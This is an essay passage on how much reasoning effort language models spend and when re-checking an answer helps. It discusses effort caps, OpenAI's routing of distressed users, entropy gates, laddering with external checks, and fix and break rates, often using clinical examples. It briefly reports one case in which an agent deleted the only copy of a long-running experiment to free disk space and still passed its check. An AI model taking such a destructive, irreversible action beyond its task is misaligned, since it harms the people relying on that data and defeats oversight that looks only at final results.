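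Organisations can also restrict their own staff, but the controls Anthropic describes only limit how high the effort can go. Anthropic's *Manage model access for your organization* explains how administrators can cap the effort level on each model, and notes that higher levels consume more usage. According to Anthropic's *What's new*, a similar cap was added to Claude Code in September 2026. If several caps apply there, the lowest applies, and every level below it stays available. A hospital could therefore use these caps to prevent its staff from choosing max effort, but not from choosing low. Software that lowers a request to a maximum could just as easily raise one to a minimum, so the lack of a minimum is unlikely to be due to technical difficulty.

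### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI did give a safety reason for one limit. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, which it published on 2 September 2025, said that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to get around them.

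By late September OpenAI was testing the system on a broader category, "sensitive and emotional topics." Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many paying users objected. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they couldn't disable the switching and often couldn't tell when it happened. One wrote that adults should choose the model that suits their own "workflow, context, and risk tolerance." The Decoder described a user's technical review, which found that ChatGPT often rerouted harmless emotional or personal messages. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users welcomed the safety features.

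Some misrouting was almost unavoidable, because the conversations that needed rerouting are so rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In 100,000 messages, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 45 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so only about 4% of the flagged messages would be genuine. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A slower or more guarded reply is a small harm compared with missing a suicidal user, but people who had paid for a particular model got such replies repeatedly.

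OpenAI soon stopped relying on longer reasoning for these conversations. On 3 October 2025 it announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, and said the model now handled such questions as well as GPT-5 Thinking. Its release notes included no figures for that comparison. ChatGPT would send distressed users of non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that they got help more quickly. OpenAI later reported that the updated default model met its standards in 92% of more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, up from 27% for the August version. On suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. These are automated scores on cases that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and clinicians who reviewed such responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

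In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. The Decoder pointed out that free and Go users also lost the distress safeguard as a result. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

OpenAI required extra reasoning because it expected safer replies, then dropped the requirement once it judged that a faster model gave them too. If OpenAI's comparison was right, a permanent rule sending these users to a reasoning model would have made them wait longer for little or no benefit. A rule could instead require a minimum score on tests of such conversations and let deployers choose how to reach it. But OpenAI wrote the tests and judged the results itself, so such a rule would constrain it only if an outside body ran the tests.

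### When a limit is wrong for the task

Defenders of deployer control reply that a provider can't set a sensible minimum for a task it has never seen. *RT-Safe* (2026), for example, tested eight models at three effort levels as they steered agents through 36 difficult navigation tasks in real time. Moving from the provider's default to the highest level raised the share of completed tasks from 94.1% to 94.8%, but it also raised collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. Every model responded more slowly and scored worse on safety at the highest level than at the medium one. A provider that required the highest level for safety would therefore have caused more collisions.

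This is stronger evidence about delay than the game experiments of Pan and colleagues, because each model was compared with itself at different effort levels. However, the agents completed only 0.7% of tasks safely at the default level and none at the highest, so a responsible deployer would not have used them at any level.

Supporters of limits can answer that a minimum can allow exceptions. A provider could set one for high-risk uses and let a deployer go below it after submitting test results from its own task, with serious errors counted separately. A robot maker could then show that low effort causes fewer collisions. The owner of the health app would have to show that low effort doesn't harm users, which is harder than showing that it saves 4 cents a question.

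Such a scheme would need someone to judge the evidence, and small tests would still miss the rare errors that most justify a limit. Deployers who objected could also avoid the scheme by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

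## The case for deciding question by question

A deployer or provider that sets one effort level does so before anyone has seen the question. At medium effort, a clinic's model may spend too long on a request to move an appointment and too little time on a patient who takes nine medicines. On the third view, any fixed level is wrong for some questions, so what matters is the event that triggers the model to reconsider its answer.

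*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* concludes that effort should be "dynamic rather than fixed in advance." It compares real methods with an ideal router, which always picks the cheapest effort level that succeeds on each task. Nobody could build this router, because it would need the results before the work began, but the comparison shows how much a good trigger could save.

*Parthenon Law* (2026) tested two AI agents on ten hard legal tasks and found that the best effort level varied by task. On a few tasks, accuracy at the highest level was less than half that at medium, because the extra reasoning entrenched a wrong approach. Checking every step is also wasteful. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks unaided. With a verifier choosing among five candidate actions at every step, it solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost.

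### When the model decides

Anthropic's adaptive thinking lets Claude decide on each request whether to reason before answering, and how much. Claude can also reason between tool calls, after reading each result. A single conversation can include answers with and without reasoning.

The wording of a message also affects whether Claude reasons before answering. Anthropic suggests "Please think hard before responding" to encourage reasoning and "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it. If a product passes on its users' messages unchanged, a user could presumably type either phrase and change how much Claude checks its answer. The deployer can see the effect because each response includes a count of the tokens used for thinking. A clinic could log these counts to find the messages that Claude answered without reasoning.

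Models may not be good at judging in advance how much effort a task needs. When *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* had models pick their own level from the task description, the models did no better overall than a random choice. Adaptive thinking is more flexible, since a model that has started reasoning can continue if the problem turns out to be hard. But if a hard question looks easy, the model may answer without reasoning at all.

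The model also has to decide when to stop reasoning. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five open-weight models produced 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer.

Extra reflection sometimes does harm. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe "answer drift", in which a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it for a wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole trace one score, so it penalises the reasoning that led to the right answer as much as the reflection that led away from it. Their training method, DASH, instead scores each stretch of text between one proposed answer and the next. Suppose the right answer is 12, and a trace proposes 9, then 12, then 12 again and finally 15. The stretch from 9 to 12 earns a reward, and the stretch that only confirms 12 earns a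 smaller one. The stretch from 12 to 15 incurs a penalty, which in the standard version increases with the length of the stretch.

On four sets of difficult maths problems, adding DASH to the better of two standard training methods raised a small model's average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy fell by 2.8 points on one set. DASH needs an answer key to tell useful reflection from harmful reflection. A provider could use medical exam questions, which have known answers, but would then have to test whether the model also stopped reconsidering at the right time with real patients.

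A deployer that runs an open-weight model can add a stopping rule without retraining it. In Min and colleagues' method, a small detector flags any reasoning step that largely repeats the one before, and the software then asks the model for a trial answer. It normally stops the model only if the model is more than 98% confident in that answer and gives the same answer with almost the same confidence at the next flagged step. This method used 26% fewer tokens on average without reducing accuracy. A model can repeat an answer several times before correcting it, and a simpler rule that stopped as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed cut one model's average accuracy from 58.0% to 35.1%.

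Letting the model decide gives much of the control to the provider, whose training determines which questions the model treats as hard.

### When measured uncertainty decides

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of one possible token, and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the next token must be one of four answer letters. If the model gives one letter 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. If it gives each letter 25%, the entropy is about 1.39 nats, the highest possible with four options.

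An entropy gate repeats only the questions on which the model was uncertain. Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, built one for multiple-choice questions with ten options, for which the maximum entropy is 2.30 nats. The model answers once, and the software accepts the answer if the entropy of the letter probabilities is no more than 0.8 nats and the top letter has a probability of at least 60%. Otherwise, the software sends back the question and the first answer, with a note that the model's output was uncertain and an instruction to work the problem out afresh. The note doesn't indicate whether the first answer was wrong, and the model's second answer is final.

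On 12,032 questions, the gate sent back 61% of the answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained almost as much accuracy as re-asking every question did.

Confident mistakes never trigger this gate. Of the 4,685 answers it accepted, about 510 (11%) were wrong. On the reasoning version of the same model, Sun also tried a gate that re-asked less readily. It sent back 21% of answers, and Sun's figures imply that it accepted about 40% of the wrong ones. A clinic that relied on such a gate would not recheck a confident error about a heart attack.

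The thresholds also need resetting for each model and subject. The gate that flagged 21% of the reasoning model's answers for re-asking flagged 57% and 65% of those from two Qwen3 models. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Sun's main gate sent back 42% of answers on health but 98% on law, where it was hardly selecting.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, avoid a fixed threshold. They average the entropy over every token in a response and single out the most uncertain 20% of responses. On maths problems, a second attempt helped a small Qwen model more in this group than in the rest. But the rest was four times as large and accounted for about 60% of the total improvement, which a gate set at 20% would have missed.

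Their other analyses gave conflicting results on how useful entropy is. When they controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy did not clearly predict whether the small model's second answer would be right. In a smaller test with three differently worded prompts, entropy was a strong predictor.

A deployer can build such a gate only if it can see the token probabilities. Otherwise it would have to rely on the model's own estimate of its confidence, which Sun warns can be unreliable. Token entropy is also harder to interpret in free text, because it reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the answer. For example, a model may consistently advise getting an ambulance for a patient but vary between starting with "Call" and "Please".

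### When an external check decides

Laddering moves up from the lowest effort only when an answer fails an external check. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* tests a version with two rungs, which goes straight from the lowest level to the highest. The expected cost of that version is:

cost = cost at low effort + P(check fails) × cost at high effort

Suppose a low-effort attempt costs 1 unit and succeeds 80% of the time, while a high-effort attempt costs 5. If a perfect check sends only the failures to high effort, the expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, compared with 5 for always using high effort. At these prices, laddering is cheaper as long as fewer than 80% of cases need the second attempt.

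Now suppose the check passes a quarter of wrong answers. In 100 cases, low effort gets 20 wrong, the check catches 15 of them, and the deployer accepts the other 5 as checked. The expected cost falls to 1 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.75, so a worse check makes laddering look more efficient. If using high effort for every case would get only 3 in 100 wrong, laddering costs 65% less but makes more mistakes, even if high effort corrects all 15 cases it receives.

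A check can also reject correct answers. If it rejects a tenth of them but catches every wrong one, 28 cases in 100 need a second attempt and the expected cost rises to 2.4. The faulty grading program that Liu and colleagues used rejected the same correct work at every effort level. A ladder would have retried that case up to the highest level, and it would still have failed. Those identical failures led the researchers to the fault, so a deployer should inspect any case that fails at every level before blaming the model.

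In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, laddering solved at least as many tasks as the top effort level for every model and benchmark. However, it used the benchmark's own marking as its check. With perfect marking, a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds, so two attempts should rarely do worse than one.

Giving a model a good way to check its work can matter more than raising its effort. The software company Latitude had Claude Opus 5 fix bugs. When the model could run the tests, it succeeded in 18 out of 18 attempts at every effort level. With the tests hidden, it succeeded in none of 13 attempts at low effort and 8 of 13 at max. The hidden-test result comes from a single bug, which Latitude chose because it was the only one in its set on which the models' results had ever differed.

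Even a correct check may cover only the final result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It made room by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the project and passed, so laddering would have accepted the run at the first rung.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

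Deployers would not need an external check if the model could reliably spot its own errors. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces on simple tasks such as arithmetic, sorting words and matching brackets, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. In one trace, for example, a model left out a word while sorting a list alphabetically. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were in the four tasks they labelled. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

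When the researchers gave a model the location of a mistake, it could often correct the answer, and it rarely made correct answers wrong. This suggested that self-verification failed mainly because models couldn't find their mistakes. It also meant that an outside signal could be useful even if it only identified the faulty step.

Models have improved since then, but they now do much longer tasks. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, correctly judged 81.6% of the steps taken by tool-using agents but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. Rahman and colleagues used software and computer tasks that averaged about 30 steps and sometimes reached 200. The best of six large models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the first mistake in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. These figures don't show that models have got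 worse since 2023, because the 2023 traces were mostly much shorter. Providers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

A small specialist model did better than all six. Rahman and colleagues trained a verifier called Scout on labelled mistakes and used it to choose among an agent's attempts at the same task. This raised the agent's success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks. Tyen and colleagues had also found that a small trained classifier located mistakes better than a large model that was simply asked to find them. Deployers may therefore get a better check from a separate verifier than from asking the main model to look again, if someone has labelled enough mistakes of the right kind.

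Such labels are scarcer in medicine. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tests error location on 450 medical reasoning traces, half of which contain an error that the researchers inserted. A method that finds inserted errors might still miss the ones that models make on their own.

### Advice with no quick check

Critics of laddering object that it suits programming, where tests run in seconds, much better than medicine or law. A doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether a mole is harmless, and a flaw in a contract may stay hidden until a dispute years later. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* accepts that many deployments lack a reliable check and calls laddering a stopgap.

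Deployers can still check parts of an answer. Software can compare a dose with a reference table, look for a drug among the patient's recorded allergies, or confirm that a cited court case exists. These checks catch errors in what the model wrote but not in what it left out, such as a question about pregnancy. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest type of reasoning error to detect, both for people and for all six models it tested. Unlike a contradiction, an omission leaves nothing in the text for the reader to point to. A clinic could catch some omissions by requiring certain facts, such as pregnancy status, before the software releases advice about a drug, but this works only for omissions that somebody has foreseen.

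The top rung of the ladder can also be a person. Sun suggests that in critical uses, a system should refuse to answer or pass the case to a human if the model is still uncertain after its second attempt. If a clinician's review costs 50 in the units used above and 5% of cases need one, reviews add an average of 2.5 per case, which is more than the whole cost of laddering with a perfect check. The clinician would still not see cases where the model is confident but wrong.

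The clinic could therefore also have clinicians review a random sample of the answers that passed the check. If 5% of those answers were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about 10 errors, enough to show that the check was poor. Like a small effort sweep, the sample would probably miss the rarest errors, so the clinic would still have to choose an effort level for those in advance.

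## Does a second look correct more answers than it spoils?

A clinic that sets reconsideration in advance needs to know how many wrong answers a second look corrects and how many right ones it spoils. Early evidence suggested that it spoils more than it corrects. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review their answer and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, so the request for a review may have led the model to switch to one of them.

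Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to decide when to stop reviewing, so the model could not change a right answer. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Another study had put useful instructions in the review prompt that were missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better first prompt for that study's writing task, the model scored 81.8% without any review, and a review lowered the score to 75.1%.

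They also tested majority voting as another use for the extra tokens. Copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. A second look therefore has to do better than a vote that uses the same number of tokens, as well as better than the first answer alone.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its first answers right, and reconsideration has a fix rate *r* and a break rate *b*. The right answers after the second look are the ones the model kept plus the ones it fixed:

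new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)r − ab. This is positive only when

a < r / (r + b)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. If a second look fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, the break-even accuracy is 80%. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 gains 8 and loses 3. At the same rates, a model that starts with 90 gains 2 and loses 4.5, because a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to lose.

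Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates on older models by simply asking each question again. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo fixed about 24% of its wrong answers and broke about 3% of its right ones. At those rates, asking again lowers accuracy if it starts above 88%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, broke about 8% of its right answers but fixed 45% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

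The same formula predicts what happens when a deployer keeps asking a model to reconsider. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where the model sees only its latest answer in each round and both rates stay constant. Accuracy then moves towards r/(r + b), rising if it starts below that level and falling if it starts above. The predictions closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds of self-correction across several models and tests.

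### What a cue to reconsider did

In the largest recent experiment of this kind, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro took a model's first answer, then queried the model again with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Across 320,000 pairs of maths answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. With the cue, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong.

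Those counts look like a two-to-one success, but the model had about 217,000 wrong answers to fix and only 103,000 right ones to break. As shares, the two rates are almost equal, at roughly 23% each. The cue helped because the model was wrong two times out of three. The same calculation works for the paper's other results:

| Model and task | First answers right | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy | Second answers right |
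|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 50.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 7.2% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | 66.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

At the rates in the first row, a model that started at 90% accuracy would fall to about 72%, so we can't assume the headline gain would carry over to a stronger model. The 72% isn't a forecast, though, because a model that accurate would probably break far fewer than 23% of its right answers, as GPT-4 Turbo did. The rates don't even carry over between small models on similar problems, since the cue helped Qwen2.5-7B and hurt Llama 3.1-8B.

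Some of these changes also happened by chance, because most runs used random sampling. If the model had a 32% chance of solving each problem, asking again would fix 32% of its wrong answers and break 68% of its right ones, and accuracy would stay at 32% on average. Chance therefore inflates both rates but doesn't explain a net gain of 8.4 points over so many pairs. Part of that gain might come from extra tokens rather than better judgement, because the instructions limited each maths response to 750 tokens and the second attempt had a fresh allowance.

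The crossword row probably reflects chance. The model spoiled 62% of its few right answers, which suggests that many of them had been lucky guesses. It corrected 5,380 answers and spoiled 5,004, for a net gain of less than half a point.

The break-even formula also helps explain the study's entropy gate. On maths, the cue raised accuracy from 19.7% to 35.1% in the most uncertain fifth of responses, and from 35.9% to 41.8% in the rest. If the model corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates in both groups, about 23% each, the formula would predict 33.9% and 42.7%, close to the actual results. On these figures, the gate worked mainly by selecting questions the model had got wrong, and the model was only slightly better at revising when it was uncertain. That would also explain why entropy predicted little about the second answer once d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled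 for whether the first was right.

### When the model changes course unprompted

A cue forces a second look on every question, whereas a reasoning model at higher effort reconsiders when its training leads it to. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched their reasoning traces for these unprompted changes. They counted a trace only if it contained a phrase such as "wait" and another model judged that the trace actually corrected or abandoned its earlier approach. About 6% of traces met both conditions.

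These changes seldom helped. For the smallest model, traces with a change of course were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. This gap overstates the harm, because most of the changes came in a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. On maths alone, the rates were 14.4% and 32.7%, and comparing attempts at the same problem narrowed the difference to about 8 points. Even this smaller difference doesn't prove that changing course caused the errors, since a model may be more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly. On crosswords, traces with a change were right more often, but the advantage was no longer statistically clear after a similar adjustment.

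Newer models do better. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last answers within each trace, which gives fix and break rates for unprompted reconsideration. The test used 400 rebus puzzles, pictures that encode a word or phrase and often require reinterpreting a clue. Accuracy rose from first to last answer in all eleven models, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max fixed 22.8% of its wrong first answers and broke 5.9% of its right ones, raising its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 14.6% to 19.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 4.5% to 15.9% without breaking any right answers.

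These results are the best recent evidence for letting models reconsider, but they probably overstate the benefit. The first answer in a trace may be a tentative idea that the model wouldn't have submitted as its final answer. The comparison also leaves out many puzzles for some models. Doubao 2.1 Pro, for example, was right on 86.4% of the puzzles in the comparison but 41.2% of the full set. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the recorded reasoning averaged only about 105 characters per puzzle, so most of its reconsideration may be missing from the record.

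The same traces contain many failed attempts at reconsideration. Depending on the model, 33 to 67% of cases in which it identified a conflict between its answer and the clues led to no effective revision. Doubao 2.1 Pro found a better interpretation 1,084 times but failed to adopt it in 653 of those cases. These models often found a mistake and failed to fix it, whereas Tyen and colleagues had attributed the weakness of self-verification mainly to difficulty finding mistakes. When Guo and colleagues removed the earlier reasoning at the point of conflict, models kept the wrong answer significantly less often, although they reached the right one only modestly more often. Starting afresh may therefore work better than rereading a long trace that supports the first answer.

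### Answers that are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like Huang and colleagues' on five newer models. They set randomness to its minimum, which removes most changes due to chance. When the models' results were pooled, a second look improved them on every benchmark, though the size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

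The biggest gains came on a logic problem called SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into each clause. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On average, a second look removed about two thirds of the errors on this task.

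By contrast, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%, and it changed 77% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. When a model has to guess, it can't learn much from reviewing its answer.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview comes closest to the case that worried Huang and colleagues, a strong model with few mistakes left. On multiple-choice reasoning problems, it corrected 25% of its wrong answers and spoiled 3.5% of its right ones, for a break-even accuracy of about 88%. Its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. So a second look no longer made a strong model worse, but it added little. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already have corrected itself while reasoning.

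They also had two other models rate how easily someone could check the answers in each sub-task of the reasoning benchmark. Sub-tasks with easily checked answers gained more from a second look (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). Film recommendations, which offer little to check against, did not improve or got worse. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. This suggests that a second look would help a clinic more with setting a dose that must stay under a stated limit than with choosing which specialist a patient should see.

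Stav and colleagues didn't resolve one of the 2023 objections, because they didn't compare a second look with voting over several answers using the same amount of compute. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rates of correcting and spoiling answers may be even better.

### Can prompts or training improve the rates?

Rewording the request to fix more wrong answers usually breaks more right ones too. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over three tests. Asking the question again fixed 29% of wrong answers and broke 9% of right ones. A prompt that told the model to look for errors fixed 49% but broke 32%. This lowered the break-even accuracy, above which a second look does more harm than good, from 76% to 60%. A prompt that encouraged confidence fixed only 15% but broke just 4%. A deployer who writes "find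 the mistake in your answer" may therefore get more corrections but lower accuracy.

Training can make a model better both at correcting wrong answers and at keeping right ones. Yang and colleagues gave a model questions together with a right or wrong first answer, and trained it to produce the correct final answer in either case. It did better on both measures than a model trained on questions and answers alone.

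Models can also learn to correct themselves through reinforcement learning. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes SCoRe, a 2024 method in which the model answers, receives a warning that "there might be an error in the solution above", and answers again. In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the model would normally have written. Otherwise the model could earn the reward just by changing its first answer. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), in a survey of this work, credits reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, with making self-correction usable. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that supervised training can also work if the examples include first answers for the model to judge.

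These gains don't appear everywhere. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) reports that a method called LEAF raised one small model's fix rate on science questions from about 29% to about 51%, but lowered another model's fix rate on programming problems. Both results come from problems used in training, so they may not hold on new ones.

Deployers who can't train a model can still change how it reconsiders. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), the model judges its answer with the help of stored reflections on past cases, and writes a new one only if it judges the old one wrong. In one comparison, this fixed 38.6% of wrong answers and broke 4.5% of right ones, while a method with four rounds of revision fixed about 8.8% and broke 14.0%. At those rates, the first method raises overall accuracy if the model starts below about 90%, and the second only if it starts below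 about 39%. This suggests that whether reconsideration helps depends on the method, even for the same model.

### Checks that only confirm

Most re-checks change nothing. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided four open-weight models' reasoning traces on maths problems into steps and had GPT-5 label the steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning. These steps often made up a third or more of the trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about 40 to 58% of these steps were re-checks of an earlier result rather than changes of strategy. Roughly 85 to 95% of the re-checks confirmed the result.

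The 5 to 15% figure is the share of re-checks that correct something, which is different from the fix rate, the share of errors that get corrected. If 90% of a model's intermediate results are right, a perfect checker will correct only 10% of the results, even though it catches every error. Calculating the fix rate requires knowing how many of the wrong results the model re-checked and caught. A low share of corrections may also be enough to matter. If one re-check in ten finds a real error, a trace with ten re-checks contains one correction on average, and in a maths problem one uncorrected slip can spoil the final answer. The counts also can't be used to tell whether a re-check that confirmed a result was a real test or rationalization.

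The models seemed to make these checks in the wrong places. The easiest of the four benchmarks had the highest share of self-commentary, and re-checks made up more of that commentary on the simpler problems. Long and colleagues then tried removing the checks that looked unnecessary. They collected past re-checks from the same model and recorded whether each had corrected anything. When the model began a new re-check, their software looked up similar past ones and, if those had nearly always confirmed the result, inserted a short instruction to carry on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy.

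That is good evidence that a deployer can remove some checks with little loss of accuracy in mathematics, where the same operations recur and an answer key shows which checks mattered. A clinic would struggle to build a record of which checks mattered. It would also risk losing the rare check that matters, because a method that learns from similar past cases is most likely to suppress a check on an error absent from those cases.

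### Right answers that a model reaches and then loses

A model can also spoil an answer before anyone sees it, as in the answer drift Lee and colleagues described. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often this happens. They cut each reasoning trace at every line break and added a fixed text that made the model answer immediately. If any of these early answers was right but the final one was wrong, they called the extra reasoning harmful overthinking. If the final answer was also right, they called it verbose.

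In one example, a model had to identify which animal would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first gave the right answer, krill, then switched to herring, although its explanation stated that herring would increase. In most of the harmful traces, the model either drew a conclusion that didn't follow or misread the picture. Arithmetic errors were less common.

Models that reason about images reached a right answer but then finished with a wrong one on an average of about 10% of questions. The rate was higher for text-only models on harder tests. For Qwen3, it was 22.1% on graduate-level science questions and 33.3% on competition maths problems. If Qwen3 had stopped at its first right answer every time, it would have scored 77.9% on the science questions instead of 55.8%.

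No deployer could reach 77.9% this way, because knowing when to stop requires the answer key. The method also gives the model many chances to be right by luck. Five random guesses among four options will include the right one 76% of the time, and Qwen3's science traces averaged about 125 steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should produce a stronger effect in multiple-choice questions than in open ones, whereas in their image tests the effect was weaker, at 11% compared with 24%. That is reasonable, but the two kinds of question also differed in content, so some of the "lost" answers may still have been lucky guesses.

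The same data also support longer reasoning. Qwen3 scored 37.0% on the science questions without any reasoning and 55.8% with its full trace, so the reasoning corrected far more answers than it spoiled. On the competition problems, its score rose from 25.0% to 58.3%.

Stopping early seems the obvious cure, but it made the problem worse. Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models once their answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps:

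| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Stop after 5 unchanged steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Stop after 2 unchanged steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

A reasoning trace may go from a right answer to a wrong one and later back. If the wrong answer holds steady for a few steps, the rule stops the model there and removes its chance to recover, much like the simpler rule that Min and colleagues tried. A deployer who lowers effort to prevent overthinking will save tokens, but on this evidence shouldn't expect to lose fewer correct answers.

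### Unfinished answers in a clinical test

In medicine, a second look that appears to improve or worsen an answer may do neither. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B to maternal and child health and tested it on 217 pairs of case descriptions in which a few details separate one diagnosis from the other. A pair counted as right only if the model diagnosed both cases correctly.

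The model got 53.5% of pairs right with thinking off and 45.2% with thinking on and capped at 3,000 tokens. A deployer who saw only these two numbers would conclude that reasoning made the diagnoses worse.

The drop happened mainly because the model often didn't finish. In 94 of the 434 cases, it returned no usable answer, and the evaluation counted these cases as wrong. Most of those traces were still going near the cap. When the researchers closed the reasoning and asked for an answer, allowing up to 512 more tokens, the share of correct pairs rose to 63.6%, 10 points higher than when the model answered directly.

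Most of this rise came from the model reporting diagnoses it had already reached, not from a successful second look. In 75 of the 94 unfinished cases, the trace already contained a stated diagnosis, and the continuation returned the same diagnosis in 67 of those 75. Software that copied out the last stated diagnosis, without running the model again, brought the score to 59.4% and restored 30 of the 40 pairs that the continuation had restored.

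A few continuations did change the diagnosis. One replaced juvenile arthritis with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, which corrected a wrong answer. Another dropped a clotting disorder from a diagnosis of bleeding after childbirth, which made a correct answer incomplete. The second kind of change is easy to miss because the main diagnosis stays the same, even though the missing detail affects treatment.

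More tokens alone would have helped only slightly. Of the 102 cases without an answer at 2,000 tokens, just 8 had one by 3,000. In many unfinished traces, the model kept restating a choice it had already made. In nearly half of the unfinished traces with a stated diagnosis, the model selected that diagnosis at least twice in the last 500 tokens, compared with 4% of the traces that finished normally.

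These figures come from one adapted model and an automated marker, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But with any hard token limit, it is easy to mistake a missing first answer for a wrong one. Deployers should separate the two before crediting a second look with correcting answers.

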